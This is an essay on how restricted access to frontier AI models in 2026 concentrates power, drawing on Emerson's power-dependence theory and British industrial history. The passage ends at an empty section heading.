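# Preparing society for the political effects of concentrated AI access

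## How access to the strongest AI came to be restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress, Harris and Cho describe frontier models as the most capable of the foundation models, a larger group that developers train on large datasets and customers use for many purposes. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models.

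Most customers don't have a copy of the model they use. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers or a cloud company's, where the model runs. The developer therefore controls every use and can raise the price, refuse some kinds of request, keep a log or close an account. A customer whose account is closed can no longer run the model.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The best open-weight models lag some months behind the frontier, so they reduce the effect of restrictions on the strongest models but don't eliminate it. Both open-weight and closed models need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run them, and compute is scarce enough to limit access on its own.

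Until the spring of 2026, almost anyone with a credit card could use a model at or near the frontier. Access is concentrated when only a few people, firms or agencies can use the most capable AI, while others have weaker systems or none. The access gap is the difference, measured in capability or in months, between what the best-placed users have and what the public can use. A gatekeeper is the company or government body that decides who may use a system. An elite is a small group whose decisions bind many others, who have little means of refusing those decisions or replacing the group. Early access alone does not make an elite. A bank that gets a flaw-finding model before its competitors has an advantage over them but binds nobody. An official who can give the model to one bank and withdraw it from another, without appeal, is much closer to being part of an elite.

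Discussing remedies requires one more term, social technology, which means a repeatable way of organising people, such as an office, a rule, a procedure or a form of ownership. The economists Richard Nelson and Bhaven Sampat used the term to explain economic performance, and distinguished it from physical technology. A factory needs machines, but it also needs a settled way of dividing and coordinating the work of the people who run them. Some political scientists and computer scientists now use the term for any systematic means of reorganising relations among people, which includes markets, bureaucracies, democracy and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Nelson and Sampat's usage is more useful for asking how to govern access to AI, because it separates the way people are organised from the technology they use.

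### From Project Glasswing to the December meeting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and exploit them. Citing this ability, the company released it only to about 50 partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Cut Off*, an AI policy essay by Anton Leicht, describes start-ups, systems integrators and allied governments scrolling to the partner list and finding only a limited selection of US corporations. OpenAI then also chose a limited release, through a programme called Daybreak, for a cybersecurity model of reportedly similar ability. At this point the companies alone decided who could use these models.

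Anthropic's relations with the US government were already poor. On 27 February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from the military's use of its models. By late September, Anthropic had one win and one loss in the lawsuits that followed, according to Harris and Cho. Mythos gave officials a reason to want early access to such models from every developer. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Department of Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May, and the companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* describes a leaked draft of an executive order that would have given agencies three months with each new frontier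 model before release. The White House withdrew the draft over worries about innovation and came back with a shorter window, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, agencies build a classified test of models' cybersecurity capabilities, and a model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before wider release. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes a clause under which the developer may also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) notes that the order creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance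 or permitting. But the clause on partners gave officials a role in choosing who gets early access, which Anthropic and OpenAI had until then decided alone.

A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls, telling Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". According to Slaughter and May, the worry was that users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers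 were already using.

On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 approved US organisations and agencies. The same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that limiting access would undercut the president's own strategy of outrunning China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

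Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), limits on Mythos 5 stayed in place for organisations outside the United States, and Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. It is hard to tell how much of this was policy and how much was a quarrel with one company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds both a general turn towards treating access as a security matter and the singling out of Anthropic as a public example. The lawyers in Slaughter and May's interview also worry that a handful of officials make these decisions. Amazon reportedly took its concerns about Mythos to the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

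In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Quartz (2026), relaying the same reporting, said companies would need approval from a central body under a new programme, Gold Eagle, before they brought partners into a launch. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, contrasts the official term "voluntary" with the account of CNBC's sources. The evidence for June is firmer, because OpenAI said publicly that month that the administration was approving its customers. The July claim of a standing power over every launch comes from unnamed people,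 and the White House disputes it.

Officials said the voluntary framework was finished by its deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favoured the big companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, who had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, treats it as in effect a licensing system, and notes that outsiders could not establish which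 models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Meanwhile, the White House took a lighter approach to safety in general. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December, officials and signatories met to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. These milestones cover the monitoring of models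 and do not address how users are chosen.

The most recent restriction came from a company, Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Amodei gave different reasons for the two decisions, which press accounts tended to conflate. He said the releases were postponed because safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. He delayed training mainly to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely it keeps to human intentions and values. Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted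 the delay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Leicht's three causes

Leicht wrote *Cut Off* after the launch of Daybreak, while it was still unclear what Washington would do. He argued that Mythos was an early case of a lasting trend, with three causes that reinforce one another: security, scarce compute and the interests of the US government.

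Security covers two dangers, misuse and distillation. A model that can repair software can also be used to attack it, so a cautious developer gives it to defenders first. Distillation is the copying of a model through its outputs. A rival buys ordinary access, sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining part of the original's ability without paying for the research behind it. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. A company whose model can be copied within six months has only that long to earn back its costs. He therefore expects stricter identity checks, narrower default access and terms that vary with geopolitics. But he also reports that many employees at the laboratories think usage rules and monitoring could deal with distillation.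 If they are right, the risk of copying justifies watching customers closely much more than it justifies turning them away.

One explanation for the restrictions is a shortage of compute. An extra copy of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing, but an AI model has to compute every answer, so serving one customer uses chips that could have served another. Leading developers repeatedly run short, and Anthropic sought capacity in a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. The usual reply is that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. Leicht accepts this but considers it beside the point, because competing firms need the best model available. Mythos-level ability may be cheap next year, but a successor to Mythos will cost more than Mythos did. A compute shortage explains the 2026 restrictions less well than security does. Anthropic explained its partner list by what the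 model could do, and a shortage of chips would more naturally lead to high prices and usage caps than to a list of approved partners.

Government interest was the most speculative of the three when Leicht wrote. He thought that agencies that review models for good reasons acquire other reasons to hold them back. For instance, an intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws would want to learn which of them a new model can find, and to use them before others install the fix. He also expected the Trump administration to treat access as a bargaining chip, since it habitually links unrelated issues in negotiations. He was partly right, because in June a government did take control of who could use a model. But the stated reason was security, and the June directive is not evidence that Washington trades access for concessions on tariffs or anything else.

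Leicht inferred from these causes the order in which different groups would get access to future models. US security agencies would come first, followed by trusted defenders, mostly US firms, and then companies that can pass demanding identity checks. The general public would get access some months after development, through chatbots and other finished products and with limits on volume. It would get unlimited use only once the next generation of models had begun the same sequence.

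### Four kinds of restriction

The events of 2026 mix several ways of keeping people out, and they differ in who decides and on what grounds.

- Restriction by price. Anyone may buy, but most cannot afford enough. No gatekeeper has to refuse anybody, and scarce compute is the main cause.
- Restriction by vetting. A gatekeeper examines applicants one by one and admits those it trusts. Glasswing and Daybreak began this way with companies as the judges, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the government as judge.
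- Restriction by nationality. A government excludes a class of people or organisations whatever their individual record, as Commerce did on 12 June.
- Reserved internal use. The developer keeps the model for its own staff and its own research, and nobody outside can buy it on any terms.

In practice, one kind of restriction turns into another. The June directive excluded only foreigners, but everyone lost access for two weeks because the company could not tell who was foreign. Approved US organizations then regained access through vetting, and a nationality limit on Mythos 5 remained after the government lifted the controls. Price and vetting can also combine. Leicht suggests that the start-ups on the approved list will be the few that can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

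Reserved internal use is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see, and it may matter most, since a developer can use a model it does not sell to help build the next one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A pause in public release would therefore widen the access gap if the laboratory kept using its new model at full speed. To address this, Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable ones. He wants a legal minimum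 of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to give outsiders access for inspection. OpenAI signed agreements in November with four evaluators, one of which, Apollo Research, will see selected unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator can inspect such a model and report on it but is not free to use it for its own business.

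### Whether this is new, and whether it will last

Sceptics have a fair case. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the danger of malicious use, then published it that November, and no disaster followed. Laboratories have long had better models than the ones they sell, if only because testing takes time. Sceptics also suspect a commercial motive, since a company slightly ahead of its rivals loses few sales by holding a model back, and calling it "too dangerous to sell" is good advertising. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's November essay, but this is weak evidence of such a motive because it covers one day's trading and followed a weekend of rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.

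Withheld models also tend to be released later in some form. Fable 5 reached the public about two months after Mythos Preview reached its partners, a short gap by most standards. But the public version came with safeguards that presumably block much of the ability that made the original worth restricting. The gap was therefore about two months for ordinary writing or programming, but it may not have closed at all for finding flaws in software.

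In 2019 a company restricted access to its own product, GPT-2, and later reversed the decision. The 2026 restrictions also involved government action, which a laboratory could not undo by changing its mind. In June 2026 a government caused the withdrawal of a product already in use and approved another company's customers under a process which that company said it did not want as a default. By October the government was working from rules it had not published.

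The signs conflict on how long the restrictions will last. The export controls ended after 18 days, and the review window in the order is 30 days. WPXI reports that Amodei thinks US developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an ability that one company withholds should soon exist elsewhere. But the reasons for restriction return with every new model, because each one is again the best at finding flaws, the most worth copying and the most expensive to run. Every restricted model could reach the public within months while the best model at any given time stays restricted. Anthropic has said that it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January 2027, so the gap between its withheld and public models could last for some time.

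## How control of access becomes power over other people

A gatekeeper's refusal harms a customer only to the extent that the customer needed the model and cannot get something similar elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Saying that someone has power means little without saying over whom, because the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. Emerson complained that his colleagues instead treated power as something a person or group has, and ranked the members of a community by how much they held. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic decided which firms could use Mythos, but the Department of Commerce could make Anthropic switch the model off.

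### Emerson's theory

In Emerson's definition, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide or withhold. It falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. The cost of using the alternative counts too, so a second supplier is a poor alternative if it takes a year to switch. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson then set the two equal. If A is a supplier and B its customer,

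power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

The customer also has power over the supplier, to the extent that the supplier depends on the customer. The stronger party's power advantage is the difference between the power each has over the other.

Power in this sense can exist without being used, so a supplier that never makes an unwelcome demand may have as much of it as one that does, though an observer would see no sign of it. The demand also need not concern the thing supplied. In Emerson's example, a person who depends on someone for love and respect lets that person draw him into crime. Leicht similarly worries that Washington would use access to AI as a bargaining chip on other issues.

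Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because they encourage the stronger party to use its advantage and the weaker party then reacts. Sometimes the weaker party just learns to mind the demands less, which he called cost reduction. A company that resents sending a gatekeeper its employees' identity documents may come to see this as ordinary good practice. The company is then more comfortable but just as dependent, and the gatekeeper can make another demand.

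Other reactions change the balance itself. Emerson derived exactly four ways to restore balance, because a relation has two sides and each side's dependence has two components, need and alternatives.

The weaker party can become less dependent by needing less of what the stronger party controls. In Emerson's account, a child whose only playmate has become domineering may lose interest in playing, presumably because the child has no alternative. A firm that keeps a frontier model out of essential work to avoid depending on it gives up much of the income the model would have brought in.

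Finding other suppliers is usually more attractive. Emerson describes home builders who all borrow from one loan agent and would welcome another. A new lender reduces the first one's power even over builders who never switch, because they now could. Open-weight models similarly reduce AI providers' power over their customers, including those who stay.

Dependants can also combine, which Emerson distinguished from finding an alternative. Builders who negotiate with the lender as one body have no new source of money, but the lender can no longer turn to one of them when another refuses. Organised labour is a familiar example. Emerson also explained authority as the product of coalitions. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but if the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Such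 a limit works only if other people know what the office is for. A company that received an odd request from an official under the White House's unpublished framework would have had trouble showing that the request exceeded the official's authority.

Finally, the weaker party can give the stronger one something it wants to keep. Emerson was thinking especially of prestige, which is easy to give and which many people value highly, but money works too. In his example, a group's most valued members need it least because other groups would gladly have them. They are the most likely to leave, so the group gives them status to keep them. A government might offer an AI developer contracts or a seat on an advisory body for the same reason. That would give the government some power over the developer, but it would also raise the standing of an already strong party.

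### Tests in the laboratory

Karen Cook and Emerson tested the theory in 1978 on small networks of people who bargained with one another. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), a review of such experiments, reports that everyone had the same number of possible partners, but the experimenters varied how much a deal with each partner was worth. All deals were equally valuable in the balanced network, while in the unbalanced one, deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the others. Because the others had only poor alternatives to dealing with the central person, the theory predicted that the central person would gain more than they did.

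The gap between what the central person and the others gained shrank to a very low level in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. Participants' behaviour reflected their power even though they did not know what position they held or how much power it gave them. If this carries over to AI, a gatekeeper can get the better side of every bargain without planning to dominate anyone.

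Cook and Emerson also found that participants used their power less when they cared about fairness or had formed a commitment to a particular partner. It is unclear how far either would restrain a large company dealing with thousands of customers it never meets. The form of the exchange may also matter. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (1999), Linda Molm and her colleagues predicted that people would use their power less when they do each other favours without agreed terms than when they negotiate binding deals. Their experiment only partly supported their specific predictions. Access to a frontier model normally comes with a contract, so it is closer to a negotiated deal.

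Later experiments are relevant to the remedies. In a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore, described by Neuhofer and colleagues, two weak participants could unite against a strong one. They united more often when the imbalance was more severe, and the coalition then split the profits almost equally with the strong participant. Willer and colleagues found in 2012 that power decreases as a network becomes denser, with more connections among its members.

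Emerson's theory is less reliable about how much power a person has. Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, and a formal version of Emerson's came ninth. Willer had helped to develop the model that came first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The rival theories also trace bargaining power to a person's place in the network, and disagree mainly about how to calculate it. A more serious limitation is that these theories can handle at most about 12 participants, while a leading AI developer has millions of customers. The experiments therefore support Emerson's account of what raises and lowers power, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how much power a real developer has.

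### A worked example

Suppose a firm gains 100 a year from a frontier model, after paying for it, and would gain 40 from the best open-weight model. If the supplier cut it off, the firm would lose 60. The supplier would lose only 2, because compute is scarce and another customer would pay nearly as much for the same computing time.

To keep access, the firm would accept any demand that costs it less than 60. The supplier might ask for a higher price, a promise not to use rival models, or the right to inspect the firm's records. The firm can only threaten the supplier with a loss of 2 in return.

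If the open-weight model improves until it is worth 90 to the firm, the firm would lose only 10 from a cut-off. The frontier model is just as useful as before, and the firm may well keep paying for it, but the supplier can extract only a sixth as much. If the supplier then releases a successor worth 200 while the open-weight model stays at 90, the firm would lose 110 from a cut-off, more than at the start. The supplier's power depends on the gap between the two models, so it can grow even as the open-weight model improves.

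Each of Emerson's four operations changes a different part of the calculation. The table starts from the original figures each time.

| Situation | Firm's loss if cut off | Supplier's loss | Supplier's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| The firm halves its reliance on AI | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| The open-weight model improves from 40 to 90 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Thirty such firms all leave if the supplier cuts off one | 60 | 60 | 0 |
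| The firm gives the supplier test data worth 20 a year | 60 | 22 | 38 |

The coalition removes the whole advantage in theory, but it is fragile. To carry out the threat, 29 firms would each have to give up 60 because of how the supplier treated one other firm. The supplier may doubt they would do this unless they have signed a binding agreement.

Measuring dependence by what a party would lose by switching to its best alternative greatly simplifies Emerson's account. He did not specify how need and alternatives combine, and subtraction is only the most convenient choice. He also wrote that such a concept has no single proper working definition and that different measures of it may disagree. His idea of need includes affection and prestige, which a firm's accounts omit. The example also assumes that the firm knows its own figures, but a firm that has replaced its staff with a model may learn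 how much worse the alternative is only after it loses access.

The example also leaves out everything between full service and none. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Many researchers objected to the undisclosed changes, and Anthropic reversed the policy. In the example, this would be like the supplier reducing the 100 to perhaps 70 without the firm knowing. A customer can't bargain over a loss it doesn't know about, or leave because of it. The protest worked somewhat like one of Emerson's coalitions, but it could only begin once people outside the company knew of the policy.

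### How an advantage in use can grow

Whoever controls access to AI has power over others, but the people who get access may also gain an advantage over those who don't, and that advantage can grow with use. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It compares users by the availability, quality and quantity of the agents they can use.

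Availability means being able to use an agent at all. The law may forbid it, the supplier may not offer it in a country, or the user may lack the money, the language or the skill. Quality covers the underlying model's abilities and the agent's speed, reliability, behavioural tendencies and access to outside systems. An agent that can reach a company's databases and make payments can carry out tasks that an equally intelligent agent without those connections can only recommend. Banks, cloud providers and software platforms control many of these connections, so they are gatekeepers too.

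Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a distributed workforce, and consider this a departure from earlier technologies. Quantity can partly make up for lower quality, since several ordinary agents may outperform one excellent agent, particularly if they differ from one another. Each additional copy of the same agent helps less. A user shut out of the best model could therefore recover some of the difference by running many weaker ones, if it could afford the compute.

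An advantage in AI agents can build on itself. A dominant firm can use its own data to make better agents, which improve its service, attract customers and produce more data. It can also automate its research on a scale that a small competitor can't pay for. When agents negotiate or bid against each other, the owner of the better one may win repeatedly. In Sharp and colleagues' account, dependence makes all these differences matter more. People with few other resources are likely to rely most on agents, so an interruption or a drop in quality would hurt them most. For example, a small business that uses an agent because it can't afford consultants would have no substitute if the agent went down, whereas a rich company could hire consultants.

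Much of this is reasoning about what agents could do. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI and work is mixed and mostly predates autonomous agents. Economy-wide studies suggest that employment has been fairly stable. In the most exposed industries, firms have hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment has held steady or grown. Some studies inside firms find that AI helps the least experienced workers most, which would narrow differences among workers who have access to it.

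Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, see a danger in that narrowing if only some people have access. They warn that people who can pay for premium AI could overtake others who spent years acquiring a skill, and that tests of ability would increasingly measure access. They also expect shortages of energy and network capacity to bring more rationing by price, region and institutional membership. For example, they have noticed that universities get specially routed connections to AI services that perform better than a private user's. They make a moral argument and do not measure how often such overtaking happens. But their argument fits the finding about inexperienced workers, because a tool that helps beginners most will overturn rankings most when only some beginners have it.

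### Who uses advanced AI

Far more people used AI for basic tasks than for advanced ones. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that nearly half of American adults used AI chatbots, most commonly to look up information. OpenAI counted more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, or roughly one in 18. Even fewer people ran agents that write software. Organisations that got early previews had more access than ordinary paying customers, and the few that could use Mythos had more still.

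These numbers are weak evidence about wealth because they don't distinguish people who find the paid version too expensive from people who find the free one good enough. They also don't show that poorer countries are being left out of basic use. ChatGPT has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, which Sharp and colleagues attribute to its plain-language interface. Even basic measurements are lacking for agents. The same paper lists agent use by income and geography, and the difference in performance between free and premium agents, among the things researchers still need to track. These figures are therefore not enough to support claims that advanced AI is already dividing rich from poor, or large firms from small ones.

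### Does unequal use produce a lasting elite?

Insiders might seize control outright, and rulers whose economy ran on AI might need their population less. Unequal use of AI could also lead to lasting control more gradually, but there are several obstacles to this.

Access to AI does not guarantee any benefit. Users also need knowledge of their own field, a way to check the results and an organisation that can act on them. Sharp and colleagues cite a field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya in which generative AI had uneven effects on business performance. A firm with early access may waste it. These requirements also limit what wider access could achieve, because the firms best able to profit from a new model tend to be those that already have skilled staff and good data. Interfaces that accept ordinary language should reduce the need for technical skill over time, but they will not supply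 the data or the staff.

Falling prices are one limit on the power that comes from controlling access to AI. Sharp and colleagues think that a start-up with cheap agents could take on work that used to require many employees. For most everyday purposes, a cheaper, less capable model may be enough. Low prices help less when people compete directly. A tenant with a competent agent is better off than a tenant with none, but may still lose to a landlord whose agent is better. More capable models also tend to cost more per unit of text, and harder tasks use more of it, so the most valuable uses can stay expensive while simple ones become almost free.

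A more fundamental objection is that adoption is slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this central to their case for regarding AI as a normal technology. If organisations need years to change how they work, a lead of a few months in access will end before most of them can turn it into a lasting advantage. The widespread use of chatbots as search engines is some evidence for this. The objection is a good reason to doubt that early access to Mythos will by itself make a bank or a software company dominant.

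Slow adoption can still be unequal, however. According to Axios, nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity by 1930, against about 10% of farms, because private utilities saw little profit in running wires to scattered customers. It took years of federal loans to bring power to the countryside, and the delay prolonged the inequality. Some users also adopt AI quickly. A developer can use its own new model for research as soon as it trusts the model, and a security team can start searching for flaws on the day it gets access. The objection is therefore strong for the economy as a whole but much weaker for AI research and cybersecurity, where restrictions mattered most in 2026.

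The last obstacle is competition among suppliers. If a rival's model would be worth 95 to the firm in the example, the firm would lose 5 by being cut off, plus the cost of switching, which may be considerable if it has built its work around one company's agents. Still, several developers are usually at most a few months apart in capability, so no single company has much power over customers who are free to choose among them.

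Competition among suppliers protects customers much less when one gatekeeper controls access to all of them. A company that Anthropic left out of Glasswing could still apply to OpenAI. But once the Trump administration was approving the users of both companies' newest models, a company it rejected for one would have needed its approval for the other too. The company could still have used models that the government was not restricting, including open-weight ones. The White House's later plan to exempt lower-cost open models from vetting would keep that option open, and officials' power over such a company would then depend on how far those models were behind the restricted ones.

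## How ordinary people gained political power during industrialisation

A gatekeeper has less power over people it depends on. Few British workers could vote in 1780, but by 1918 almost all men over 21 and most women over 30 could. Over that period, employers needed workers for their mills, the state needed soldiers, and crowds showed that they could burn farms. Some writers now argue that AI will end this mutual dependence, since a government whose machines do the work and the fighting has less reason to answer to its people. They assume that the vote spread because of this dependence, and economists and historians disagree about whether it did.

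### Output rises and wages stand still

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, when the new inventions were spreading. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

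The missing gains went mostly to the owners of businesses. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% in the mid-19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Allen argues that the new technology made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from near 10% to more than 20%. Owners invested some of these profits in more mills and machines. By about the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages then rose in line with productivity.

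If Allen is right, the vote did not end the pause in wage growth, because wages began to catch up around 1840 and working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867. In his account, wages rose because more capital increased demand for workers, and AI might break that link.

Not everyone accepts that there was a pause. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculates faster growth in wages and slower growth in output, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither series convincing. Nicholas Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers' pay could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true if the things workers bought, such as food, became more expensive relative to the things they made. In that case, workers suffered more from high prices than from a shift of income to machine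 owners. Crafts advises economists who want an example of labour-saving technology greatly reducing labour's share to look elsewhere.

### Breaking machines

National averages don't show the people who lost their living altogether. The Luddites, the best-known machine-breakers, were skilled textile workers who began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, smashing the knitting frames of employers they blamed for shoddy goods and low pay. The movement soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops. The Luddites won no lasting protection for their trades.

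Farm labourers began a larger wave of unrest in August 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The first machine dated from 1786, but farmers bought them in large numbers only after 1810, when they became cheaper and more reliable. In the Swing riots, named after the "Captain Swing" who signed threatening letters to farmers, labourers burned barns, demanded money and destroyed machines. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties before the army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

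Historians had long listed threshing machines among several possible causes of the riots, along with bad harvests and the loss of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 60 regional newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, added the machines recorded in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with the riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no known machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

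This comparison could mislead, because a farmer who expected trouble might have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers found it hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil got more machines for reasons unrelated to their workers' temper, and these parishes had not been more riotous in earlier decades. With this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison.

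The larger estimate calls for caution because the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine therefore probably represents several real ones, and a single machine would have caused fewer than six riots.

The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the remoter half, presumably because labourers near a town could leave for a job there. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples, but the results fit the idea that people fight hardest over a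 loss when they have no alternative.

### How long remedies took

Parliament first acted on factory work in 1802, with a law limiting the hours of apprentices in textile mills. The law left inspection to local visitors, and many mills ignored it. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. Most importantly, it created state-paid inspectors. An 1847 Act limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day.

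Mill workers had almost no votes when Parliament passed these laws. They campaigned for shorter hours and had allies among landowners and evangelical Christians, who disliked the factory system and would bear little of the cost of regulating it. So workers could gain from a division among the powerful long before they had any formal power.

Britain extended the vote in stages. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to the new industrial cities and the vote to men whose town property was worth at least £10 a year. The Act of 1867 extended the vote to most male householders in the towns, including many workers, and the Act of 1884 applied similar rules to the countryside. In 1918 Parliament removed the property test for men and gave the vote to most women over 30.

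| Harm | Counted from | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wages stop growing | 1800 | About 1840, wages start to catch up | 40 |
| Textile workers lose pay and status | 1811, first Luddite attacks | 1871, secure legal standing for trade unions | 60 |
| Children work in water-powered cotton mills | 1771, Arkwright's mill at Cromford | 1833, limits with state inspectors | 62 |
| Farm labourers lose winter threshing | 1810, machines spread faster | 1884, vote for rural householders | 74 |
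| Women and young people work long mill hours | 1771 | 1847, ten-hour day | 76 |
| Reform Act limits the new vote to men | 1832 | 1918, vote for most women over 30 | 86 |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement. Farm labourers waited 54 years for the vote if we count from the Swing riots rather than from the spread of threshing machines. Some remedies also came earlier in a weaker form. Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, for example, but restricted them a year later. Still, most of these delays were longer than a working life. A labourer who was 25 when threshing machines began to spread would have been 99 by the time men like him could vote, and getting the vote did not restore the winter wages that labourers had lost.

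### The vote as a promise that is hard to break

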